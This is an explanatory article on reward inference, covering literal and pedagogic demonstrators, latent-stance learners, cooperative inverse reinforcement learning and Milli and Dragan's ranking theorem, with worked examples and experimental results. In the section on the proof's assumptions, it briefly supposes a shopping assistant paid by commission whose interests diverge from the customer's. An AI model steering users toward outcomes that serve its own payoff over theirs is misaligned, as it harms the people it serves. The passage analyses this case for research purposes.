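# Inferring whether a demonstrator is teaching or simply acting while learning the reward

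## Acting, teaching and the learner's uncertainty between them

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. The learner is usually a machine, such as a household robot or a self-driving car, and the behavior it observes is called a demonstration. To draw any conclusion from a demonstration, the learner must assume something about how people's wants lead to their behavior. Most methods assume that the person simply pursues the goal. But people who know that a machine is learning from them may act in ways that make the goal easier to infer, even if this takes more time or effort. For example, someone who keeps to a paved path on the way home gives weak evidence about whether the lawn beside it is off limits, but the evidence is stronger if they chose the route to teach the learner. A learner can assume in advance that the person is teaching or that they are simply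 acting, or it can infer which is true together with what the person wants.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions to represent what a person wants. For a robot that serves drinks, it might give 2 points to tea and 0 to coffee. Engineers struggle to write a rule that produces the intended behavior in every situation, which is the main reason for learning the rule from people instead. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behavior that scores well. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list navigation in Google Maps and driving in heavy traffic among the applications of inverse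 reinforcement learning.

More than one reward function can usually explain observed behavior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a four-state example in which a high reward at any one of three states would explain the expert's choices. They proposed that the learner keep a probability for every candidate reward function and update those probabilities from the expert's actions, using Bayes' rule and a model of how the expert chooses.

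The usual model is softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann-rational choice. Better options are exponentially more likely, but the person sometimes takes a worse one:

P(a | r) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/τ)

Here a is the option the person takes, r(a) is its score under reward function r, and the sum runs over every available option b. The temperature τ sets how noisy the choice is. If tea scores 2 points more than coffee, the person picks tea 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule as the maximum-entropy description (the one that assumes least) of a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. They also point out that a demonstration is a choice from an unstated set, which contains everything the person could have done. If the learner gets that set wrong,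 its conclusions about the reward will be less accurate.

For a task with many steps, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the separate actions. It scores each action by the total reward the person can expect from taking it and then acting as well as possible.

Bayes' rule turns the choice model around. For a demonstration d,

P(r | d) = P(d | r) P(r) / Σ_r′ P(d | r′) P(r′)

where P(r) is the learner's prior, its belief before the demonstration. Suppose the learner considers two candidates, one on which tea is 2 points better than coffee and one on which the drinks are equally good, and gives each a prior of one half. The person makes tea. That had a probability of 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second, so belief in a preference for tea rises to 0.64. A second cup of tea takes it to 0.76. Had the person made coffee at the start, it would have dropped to 0.19.

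Realistic tasks have too many candidates to sum over exactly, so most of the technical work in the field goes into approximations. Bajgar and colleagues describe their approach as the first Bayesian method to learn rewards from raw pixels, and they tested it on tasks that included two Atari games.

### Literal and pedagogic demonstrators

The softmax rule describes a literal demonstrator, a person who acts to obtain the reward without regard to what an observer will learn. A learner that applies Bayes' rule with this model of the person is a literal learner.

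A pedagogic demonstrator chooses behavior partly or wholly to inform a literal learner about the reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, illustrate the difference with someone cooking a chicken. A cook who only wants dinner works as efficiently as possible while keeping the raw meat away from other food. A cook with a novice looking on might make sure that the novice sees the handwashing, because it signals that raw meat must not touch the other ingredients. In their model the teacher asks what a literal learner would conclude from each possible demonstration, and favors those that lead to the truth:

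P(d | r, pedagogic) ∝ P_literal(r | d)^α

The right-hand side is the literal learner's belief in the true reward function after seeing d, raised to a power α. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner rescales the values to add up to 1. At α = 0 the teacher picks a demonstration at random, and as α grows the teacher settles on the most informative one. A pedagogic learner applies Bayes' rule with this model of the person in place of the softmax rule.

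People tend to choose more informative actions when they are teaching. In one experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, participants moved through a grid toward one of three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one route revealed the destination sooner. Participants who were showing took that route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were only doing the task. But the doing group still took it about a third of the time, and the showing group skipped it on more than a third of their trials, so a single path is poor evidence of whether someone was teaching.

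A demonstrator can also teach while pursuing the goal. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) give the example of a father who ties his daughter's shoes because he wants them tied and wants her to learn to tie them. They call ordinary planning instrumental and planning aimed at an observer's beliefs belief-directed, and their pedagogic demonstrator does both at once.

The hierarchy could continue, with a demonstrator who teaches a pedagogic learner, a learner who allows for that, and so on. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) concentrates on the two lowest levels. Below, a demonstrator's "stance" means whether they are literal or pedagogic.

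### The stance as a hidden variable

A designer who must choose between the two learners has to guess whether future demonstrators will be teaching or simply acting. Milli and Dragan asked which guess is safer, ranked the four pairings of learner and demonstrator, and found the literal learner more robust. A latent-stance learner avoids the choice by treating the demonstrator's stance as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects the data, and assigning a probability to each possibility. Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe such an observer, which reasons jointly about the task and whether the demonstrator means to inform anyone.

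Write z for the stance. The learner starts with a prior P(r) over reward functions and a prior P(z) over stances, which it takes to be independent of each other. After a demonstration d it computes

P(r, z | d) ∝ P(d | r, z) P(r) P(z)

for every combination of reward function and stance. The term P(d | r, z) is the softmax rule when z is literal and the teaching rule when z is pedagogic. To get its belief about the reward alone, the learner adds up the combinations that share a reward function:

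P(r | d) = Σ_z P(r, z | d)

Summing over reward functions instead gives the learner's belief about the stance. If P(z) puts all the probability on one stance, the formula reduces to the literal learner or the pedagogic learner.

### Grass and pavement

Milli and Dragan illustrate the two fixed learners with a robot that watches a person walk to a destination. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed but must learn whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal walker has no preference and takes it half the time, while a pedagogic walker always takes it to signal that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

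The pedagogic walker, who always walks on the grass, is the limiting case of the teaching rule as α becomes very large. A literal learner that sees someone on the grass is certain that grass is allowed, but one that sees someone on the pavement assigns a probability of only 1/3 to grass being allowed. To teach that grass is allowed, a teacher with α = 1 would therefore choose the grass three times in four, and one with α = 2 nine times in ten.

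Suppose the robot begins with even odds on whether grass is allowed and then sees the demonstrator walk on the pavement once. The literal learner gives this walk a probability of 1 if grass is forbidden and 1/2 if it is allowed, so it concludes that grass is forbidden with probability 2/3. The pedagogic learner gives the walk probabilities of 1 and 0, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. A latent-stance learner that also begins with even odds on whether the demonstrator is acting or teaching has four combinations of stance and rule to weigh.

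| Grass | Walker | Prior | Probability of pavement | Prior × probability | Belief after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Literal | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| Allowed | Pedagogic | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden | Literal | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Forbidden | Pedagogic | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 0.625. The belief that grass is forbidden is now 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The belief that the walker is pedagogic has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, because a pedagogic walker would have used the grass if it were allowed.

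If half of all walkers teach and half of all lawns are off limits, as the priors assume, then 80% of first walks on the pavement happen beside a forbidden lawn. The latent-stance learner's estimate of 0.8 is therefore correct for that population, while the literal learner's 2/3 is too low and the pedagogic learner's estimate is too high. When a particular walker is literal and the lawn is open, however, 0.8 is further from the truth than 2/3, though still far less wrong than the pedagogic learner's certainty that the lawn is forbidden.

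Now let the same person take the pavement twice more.

| Pavement walks | Literal learner: forbidden | Pedagogic learner: forbidden | Latent-stance learner: forbidden | Latent-stance learner: walker is pedagogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.941 | 0.471 |

The latent-stance learner stays one walk ahead of the literal learner. Each pavement walk doubles the literal learner's odds that grass is forbidden, from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1 and 8:1. The latent-stance learner's odds also double with each walk, but the first walk doubles them once more because it rules out the possibility that the walker is pedagogic and grass is allowed, which held half of the prior belief that grass is allowed. With a different prior p that the walker is pedagogic, the odds after n walks are 2ⁿ to 1 − p. A learner who starts 90% sure that the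 walker is pedagogic would be 95% sure that grass is forbidden after a single walk.

Because one person took all three walks, the learner has only one stance to infer. Three pavement walks by three different people, each with an independent even chance of being a teacher, would be stronger evidence that grass is forbidden. Each would have had only a one in four chance of choosing the pavement if grass were allowed, so the learner's belief that it is forbidden would reach 0.985.

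#### When the stance stays unknown

The last column of the second table rises back toward 0.5 but can never exceed it while the person stays on the pavement. If grass is forbidden, literal and pedagogic walkers behave identically, so observing more walks cannot help distinguish them. The column fell to 0.4 only because grass might be allowed. As that possibility becomes less likely, belief about the stance returns to the prior.

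This does not harm the estimate of the reward. The learner's belief that grass is forbidden still tends to 1, because a long run of pavement walks means the same thing under both stances. If the grass is allowed, the learner can infer both the reward and the walker's stance. One walk on the grass proves that it is allowed and raises the learner's belief that the walker is pedagogic to 2/3, and three in a row raise it to 0.889. A single walk on the pavement after that would prove the walker is literal.

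#### Recovering from a wrong first impression

Suppose grass is allowed and a literal walker happens to take the pavement on the first day and the grass on the second. After the first walk, the pedagogic learner gives the truth a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so no later observation can raise it. The walk on the grass is also impossible under the learner's only remaining hypothesis, so the calculation ends in zero divided by zero. The latent-stance learner still gives a probability of 0.2 to an open lawn and a literal walker after the first walk. Only that combination permits both walks, so its probability rises to 1 after the second. The literal learner also recovers, because it never gave the truth a probability below 1/3.

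The exact zeros depend on walkers never slipping. Softmax choice removes the zeros, but a milder form of the problem remains. If every walker who has a reason to prefer one route takes the other 1% of the time, the pedagogic learner is 99% sure after the pavement walk that grass is forbidden. The grass walk then brings it back only to even odds, because it finds a teacher's slip on the first day and a walker's straying onto a forbidden lawn on the second equally likely. The latent-stance learner ends with a probability of 0.93 that grass is allowed, close to the literal learner's 0.96, and its belief that the walker is pedagogic falls to 0.07.

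*Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2018) reports a similar result from a larger simulation. A search system offers a simulated user one word at a time and receives a yes or a no, to find the words relevant to the user's target. A "naive" user answers according to the word's relevance. A "planning" user may say yes to a poor word because the answer will steer the search toward better ones. One version of the learner assumes that each answer comes from a planning user with probability α (unrelated to the teaching exponent above). It starts with all values of α equally likely and infers α together with the user's target. This is an action mixture, in which the stance can change from one answer to the next, whereas the walker above keeps one stance throughout. Over 100 simulated searches with a naive user, a learner that expected planning did worse than a learner with the correct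 model. With either kind of user, the learner that inferred α did about as well as the learner with the correct model of that user.

#### Why the list of stances must be short

Even if two candidate stances work better than one, a designer cannot include every way people could possibly behave. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result that, in general, no learner can infer both the reward function and the person's way of acting on it from behavior alone, since many pairs of the two predict the same behavior.

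The lawn example shows the difficulty if the learner also considers a contrary walker, who keeps to the pavement when grass is allowed and walks on the grass when it is forbidden. With equal priors on the literal, pedagogic and contrary stances, one pavement walk raises the learner's belief that grass is forbidden only to 0.57. Further pavement walks by the same person move it toward 2/3 but never past it, because a contrary walker beside an open lawn behaves just like an ordinary walker beside a forbidden one. The learner also cannot tell a literal walker from a pedagogic one beside a forbidden lawn, but both lead to the same conclusion about the grass. The contrary stance leads to the opposite conclusion, so only the prior can decide between the two conclusions.

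A latent-stance learner thus depends on its designer to leave out such candidates or give them very low prior probability. Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a model on examples of behavior paired with known rewards, so the designer need not describe any stance. Their method needs a collection of such examples and assumes that people will behave after deployment as they did in the training data.

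## Why a literal learner loses less when it is wrong about the person

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley argued that robots should expect people to teach them. When a person and a robot share a goal, both gain if the person acts informatively and the robot takes this into account. But in Milli and Dragan's ranking, a literal learner paired with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic learner paired with someone who is simply acting.

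### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models reward learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions. At each step, both see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. The best pair of policies, or rules for picking an action in every situation, is the one with the highest expected total reward. The game has no separate reward for teaching, but the person still has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot gets both of them more reward. Later papers also call these games assistance games.

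Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to a pair of policies in which the person acts as if the robot were not there and the robot responds as well as it can to that behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example about office supplies to prove that the person can sometimes do better. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

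Suppose θ is 0.49. A literal person makes two staples, worth 1.02 together. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each item, they give up 0.02, but the robot infers that the two items are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is the better demonstration when 1 + 50 is more than 92 times the value of the more valuable item, which is true for θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). A literal person would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

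All of the gain in this example comes from the person, because a pedagogic robot would act just like the literal one. It would make 50 of each after seeing one of each, and 90 staples after seeing two staples.

The robot was also literal throughout the paper's larger simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time, and then the robot acted alone from a random square. The reward at each square depended on 3 or 10 features of the map, and the researchers drew 500 random sets of feature weights. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there. A teaching demonstrator gave up some reward to show the robot more of the map, for example by visiting two good areas instead of one. The robot learned a more accurate reward function from the teacher and collected more reward afterwards, with differences far too large to be chance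 (F > 962 on every measure). This is good evidence that people should teach literal robots, but it does not show that a robot should assume its demonstrator is teaching.

### Robots that expect to be taught

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, changed the robot as well. In their simulated kitchen, a person wants one of several meals and the robot does not know which. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, so the person cannot make a meal such as tomato soup alone. The pair earns a reward only if they cook the right meal. The researchers compared a literal person and robot with a pedagogic person and robot on a problem with four recipes. They varied β, the inverse of the softmax temperature, where a higher β means the person's choices are less noisy.

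| Person's choices | Success, both literal | Success, both pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No noise | 71% | 100% |

The person and the robot both change between the table's two columns, so the table does not show how much the robot's expectations contributed. A smaller example with two recipes isolates the effect of those expectations. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A teacher who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pedagogic robot infers soup and the pair succeeds. The literal robot sees the same actions but does not work out what the person wants.

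Games like this are hard to solve because a planner must consider what the person would do under every possible reward function, and the number of such plans grows exponentially with the number of reward functions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this growth by computing the person's best action directly from the robot's plan, which is possible because the person already knows the reward function. On a cooking game with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 394 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

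They also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one pedagogic and one literal. Ten of the 12 preferred the pedagogic robot, but it was clearly more successful only on the hardest problems, which had five possible recipes. Its advantage across all problems was marginal (p = 0.08). Many participants reported behaving the same way with both robots, and one picked ingredients to rule out wrong recipes with either robot. This suggests people may teach without being asked. However, the experimenters had told everyone which robot expected to be taught, and ten of the participants had technical backgrounds.

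The best pair of policies also requires the two players to coordinate, and a robot that has just met someone has had no chance to do so. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first provably efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to coordinate over many rounds. These methods guarantee that the pair's average reward will approach at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP.

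### The ranking theorem

Milli and Dragan's theorem covers any game in which the person and the learner have the same payoff. U(H, R) is the expected payoff when the person follows policy H and the learner follows policy R. The payoff can be the total reward, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or the accuracy of the learner's inference.

The definitions start from the literal person, H0, and build up:

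- The literal learner, R0, is a best response to H0.
- The pedagogic person, H1, is an improving response to R0.
- The pedagogic learner, R1, is a best response to H1.

A best response to a person is a learner policy that earns at least as much with that person as any other learner policy would, so U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R) and U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R) for every R. An improving response is a weaker condition on the person. H1 only has to do at least as well with the literal learner as H0 did, so U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0). The person can meet this condition while teaching clumsily, without finding the most informative demonstration.

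The theorem is that

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

Each inequality follows from one of the definitions:

- U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1 and so does at least as well with a pedagogic person as R0 does.
- U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 is an improving response to R0.
- U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to H0 and so does at least as well with a literal person as R1 does.

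The payoff is U(H1, R0) when a literal learner meets a pedagogic person, and U(H0, R1) when a pedagogic learner meets a literal person. The first is at least as high as the payoff when both are literal, which is at least as high as the second, so the literal learner does at least as well when it is wrong about the person. Although it has the wrong model of the person, the demonstration was chosen with a literal learner in mind. The pedagogic learner looks for meaning in choices that the literal person made for other reasons. The same proof works further up the hierarchy, for instance with a learner that expects a person who teaches pedagogic learners.

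Malik and colleagues had already simulated all four pairings in a cooking game with four recipes. When people chose noisily and the robot's model allowed for this, the pairs made the right meal 97% of the time with both pedagogic, 75% with a literal robot and a pedagogic person, 48% with both literal, and 41% with a pedagogic robot and a literal person, which matches the theorem's order. With perfectly rational people, the figures in the same order were 100%, 100%, 70% and 74%, so the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one with a literal person, contrary to the theorem. A robot that best responds to a literal person cannot have the lower true average, so the four-point gap must come from chance or from a literal robot that fell short of a best response.

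### What the proof assumes

The three inequalities form a chain only if both players maximize the same payoff, because the learner's choice of policy guarantees the first and last, while the person's choice guarantees the middle one. Suppose a shopping assistant earned a commission on expensive items. A customer who made it clearer that they wanted something cheap would be better off, but the assistant would earn less, so the middle inequality would hold for the customer's payoff and fail for the assistant's.

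The theorem also assumes that the learner responds optimally to its model of the person. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) report results that seem to contradict the theorem only if this assumption is overlooked. They trained simulated robot arms to stack blocks, pairing "naive" or "pedagogical" teachers with "literal" or "pragmatic" learners. They scored each pair by multiplying how often the learner identified the teacher's goal by how often it could reach the goals. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a pragmatic learner with a naive teacher scored 0.52, while a literal learner with a pedagogical teacher scored 0.31. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the scores were 0.73 and 0.76, respectively.

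But "pragmatic" means something different in that experiment. The pragmatic learner received a bonus in training whenever it could identify its own goal from its own movements. It had no model of a teacher who was trying to be informative, and both kinds of learner interpreted demonstrations by comparing them with what they would have done themselves. Neither learner was a best response to either kind of teacher, so the theorem does not apply to them.

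Finally, the theorem assumes that teaching never makes the person do worse with a literal learner. This can fail when the person has a different learner in mind. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who asks a robot for a red or a blue object by pressing a red or a blue button. Pressing blue to ask for the red object works as well as the obvious convention if both players expect it. But someone used to this reversed convention will always get the wrong object from a literal robot, which takes blue to mean blue, while a literal person will always get the right one. In Malik and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, teachers who planned for a pedagogic robot did better with a literal robot than literal people did. Real people may break the assumption in other ways, and when Milli and Dragan tested the four pairings on human demonstrations, the order they found differed from the theorem's.

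### The four pairings on the lawn

The grass and pavement example satisfies all three assumptions. The learner watches one walk and then states the probability that grass is allowed. Its loss is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 if grass is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. The shared payoff is the negative of this loss. A learner minimizes its expected squared error by reporting its Bayesian belief, so each learner's report is a best response to the kind of person it expects.

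Neither learner loses anything after a walk on the grass. After a walk on the pavement, the literal learner believes the lawn is open with probability 1/3, and the pedagogic learner with probability 0. If the lawn is forbidden, the literal learner loses (1/3)² = 1/9 and the pedagogic learner loses nothing. If the lawn is open and a literal person took the pavement, the literal learner loses (2/3)² = 4/9 and the pedagogic learner loses 1. A literal person takes the pavement beside an open lawn half the time, so the column for open lawns shows half of each of these losses. The expected loss is the average of the two columns before it, because the lawn is equally likely to be open or forbidden.

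| Learner | Person | Loss if grass is allowed | Loss if grass is forbidden | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0 | 1/9 | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0.167 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The losses increase down the table, as the theorem requires. A pedagogic learner paired with a literal person loses 4.5 times as much as a literal learner paired with a pedagogic person.

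### When the pedagogic learner is the better choice

A designer can choose the learner but not the people it will meet, so the designer needs to know how much each learner loses relative to the other when both face the same person. Comparing the two mismatches is not enough, because they involve different people. The literal learner's mismatch looks mild partly because its demonstrator is a teacher, and teachers give better evidence.

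With a teacher, the pedagogic learner does better by

g = U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0)

and with a literal person it does worse by

c = U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1)

If a fraction q of people teach, the pedagogic learner has the higher average payoff when qg > (1 − q)c, which is the same as

q > c / (g + c)

In the lawn example, g is 1/18 (the difference between losses of 0.056 and 0) and c is 1/12 (the difference between 0.25 and 0.167). The threshold is (1/12) / (1/18 + 1/12) = 0.6. If half of all people teach, the literal learner's average loss is 0.111 and the pedagogic learner's is 0.125. If 60% teach, both lose 0.1 on average. If 80% teach, the pedagogic learner has the lower average loss, 0.05 compared with the literal learner's 0.078.

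The theorem shows that neither g nor c is negative but does not determine which is larger, so the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The theorem does support choosing the literal learner if the designer cares only about the worst case. Both learners do worst with a literal person, and the literal learner does at least as well as the pedagogic learner with such a person. In the lawn example, the literal learner's worst expected loss is 0.167 and the pedagogic learner's is 0.25.

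The threshold also depends on how the designer scores errors. If the learner only has to guess whether grass is allowed, both learners guess "forbidden" after a walk on the pavement and "allowed" after a walk on the grass, so they do equally well whoever is walking. Under a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for assigning the truth zero probability, the literal learner does better unless every person teaches.

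#### A game that favors the pedagogic robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, answered Milli and Dragan with a case in which the literal robot fails badly. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

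A literal person who wants the wide shape puts the third block at the side. One who wants the tall shape does so half the time, because either position is correct. If the robot's prior belief in the wide shape is b, seeing the block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, this is still less than 1/2, so the literal robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts the third block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side and again completes the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, because nothing a person who wants the wide shape does can correct it.

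The pedagogic robot infers that a person who wanted the tall shape would have removed all doubt by putting the block on top. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, whatever its prior. Assuming that the person is a fully rational teacher, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this pair of policies is the best possible in every game where each goal has its own signal and sending the signal does not reduce the reward.

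They also argue that a pedagogic robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape and the robot's prior matches. With teachers, the pedagogic robot earns the pair 2 points every time, and the literal robot earns 1.5 on average. With literal people, the literal robot still earns 1.5, but the pedagogic robot earns only 1.25. It builds the wide shape for everyone who wants it, but it fails half of the larger group who want the tall one, because that half put their block at the side without meaning anything by it. These payoffs follow the theorem's order. Yet g is 0.5 and c is 0.25, so the pedagogic robot is the better choice once more than a third of people teach, a much lower threshold than in the lawn example.

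The threshold depends strongly on the prior. For any b below 1/3, it is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). If only one person in ten wants the wide shape, 78% of people must teach before the pedagogic robot outperforms the literal one.

#### Outside the four pairings

The theorem ranks the payoffs but does not limit the gaps between them. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that small, deliberately chosen biases in behavior can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

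The ranking also excludes a latent-stance learner, which is not a best response to either H0 or H1 alone. If its prior matches the true share of teachers, it does at least as well on average as either fixed learner, because it is the best response to that mixture of people. The theorem doesn't guarantee this when the prior is wrong.

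## Learners tested on demonstrations by real people

The ranking theorem assumes that the pedagogic learner has an accurate model of how people teach. To test the learners without that assumption, Milli and Dragan ran both kinds on recordings of people moving around a grid. Ho and colleagues had made the recordings in a second experiment for *Showing versus Doing*, using a task that was harder to teach than the three-goal task described earlier.

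### Showing which colors are safe

Participants crossed a grid of white, orange, purple and cyan tiles to reach a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles did not affect the score. Each of the other three colors was either safe, with no effect on the score, or dangerous, with a loss of 2 points per step, which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point.

Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people and excluded two because of missing data. Everyone first practiced on all eight reward functions, learning which colors lost points and then using that knowledge on a new grid. In the main task, the experimenters told all participants which colors were safe. Of the 58 people analyzed, 29 only had to do the task. The other 29 also had to show it to a partner. They knew that the partner would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive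 the partner's points as a bonus. Each person gave one demonstration per reward function, for a total of 464.

People only doing the task took efficient routes, which reveal little about the colors they don't cross. People showing it made detours over several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colors met.

| Average | Doing | Showing |
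|---|---|---|
| Variety of colored tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to colored tiles, after the first such visit | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Entropy is zero when all the colored tiles a person visits are the same color, and it rises as the visits spread more evenly over the colors. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01), and the difference in loops was the most striking. Teaching took more time in this grid, but the two groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps on safe tiles did not reduce the score.

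Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the tile scores that make the observed route most probable, assuming the person is simply acting. For both the participants' routes and simulated ones, the scores it learned from showing were closer to the true scores than those it learned from doing. A literal learner therefore benefited from real people's teaching, as the middle inequality of the ranking theorem requires.

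### A person who values being understood

The teaching rule in *Showing versus Doing* assigns a probability to each complete route. Milli and Dragan used a later model that plans one step at a time, introduced in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018).

The literal person in this model makes the usual softmax choice at every step, with a temperature τ_L.

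The pedagogic person chooses in the same way, with a separate temperature τ_P, but receives a different reward for each step:

r′ = r + κ[B_after(r) − B_before(r)]

The term in brackets is how much the step changes a literal learner's belief in the true reward function. The parameter κ (kappa) sets how many points a given rise in that belief is worth to the person. At κ = 0 the person cares only about the points in the grid, while with a large κ they will step on a dangerous tile if the step is informative enough.

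Over a whole route, the changes in the learner's belief add up to its final belief minus its initial one. The literal learner starts with a belief of 1/8 in each reward function, so a person who leaves it certain of the right one earns a total bonus of 7κ/8, if early and late gains count equally. The person's best next step depends on both their position and what the learner already believes, so the model can reproduce loops, in which someone returns to the same square and does something different there.

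#### One step in the model

Suppose a literal learner knows whether purple and cyan tiles are safe but gives orange a 50% chance of being safe. The person can reach the goal equally fast over a white tile or an orange one, and considers only the effect of the next step. Let τ_L = 0.5, τ_P = 1 and κ = 5.

A literal person steps onto orange half the time if it is safe, but only 1.8% of the time if it is dangerous, because the step then loses them 2 points. A step onto orange therefore raises the literal learner's belief that orange is safe from 50% to 97%, and a step onto white lowers it from 50% to 34%.

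A teacher who knows that orange is safe gets a bonus of 5 × 0.465, or 2.3 points, for stepping on it and loses 5 × 0.163, or 0.8 points, for stepping on white. The difference is 3.1 points, so the teacher chooses orange 96% of the time. If orange is dangerous, the teacher chooses it only 0.6% of the time, because stepping on it would lose 2 points and mislead the learner. A pedagogic learner uses these percentages to interpret the step.

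| The person steps on | Literal learner: orange is safe | Pedagogic learner: orange is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 97% | 99% |
| White | 34% | 4% |

The two learners draw nearly the same conclusions when the person steps on orange, but they differ in how much they infer when the person doesn't, as they did for a walk on the pavement.

#### The two learners

Each learner in Milli and Dragan's test inverts one of the two models of a person. It starts by considering all eight reward functions equally likely and guesses the most probable one at the end of the route. The pedagogic learner must also compute what a literal learner would believe after each step. One sentence in the 2019 paper describes the pedagogic learner as assuming a literal person, but the accompanying equation uses the pedagogic model. Milli corrects the wording in her doctoral dissertation, *Learning Objective Functions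 from Many Diverse Signals* (2022).

Milli and Dragan took their parameters from Ho and colleagues, who had chosen values that made simulated routes look like the participants' routes. Ho and colleagues simulated people doing the task with a temperature of 0.08, so these simulated people almost never made a serious mistake. But the teachers in their model expected the observer to assume far more noise, a temperature of 3. At that temperature, one step onto orange in the example above raises a literal learner's belief that orange is safe only to 60%. A second such choice raises it to 68% and a third to 76%, so a teacher who expects such a cautious observer has a good reason to loop.

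Ho and colleagues had already found some evidence that the model describes how people teach. They compared it with a version in which the observer learns almost nothing from the person's actions, so teaching has no point. The full model fit significantly better for seven of the eight reward functions among people who were showing, and for one of the eight among people who were only doing the task.

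### Accuracy with real and simulated people

Milli and Dragan scored each pairing by how often the learner's guess matched the true reward function exactly. A learner that got two colors right and one wrong received no credit, and random guessing would succeed one time in eight. Under this rule, the learner's best response to the person is to guess the most probable reward function, if its model of the person is correct.

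| Learner | Participants | Place in the theorem's order | Place with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Showing | 1 | 2 |
| Literal | Showing | 2 | 1 |
| Literal | Doing | 3 | 3 |
| Pedagogic | Doing | 4 | 4 |

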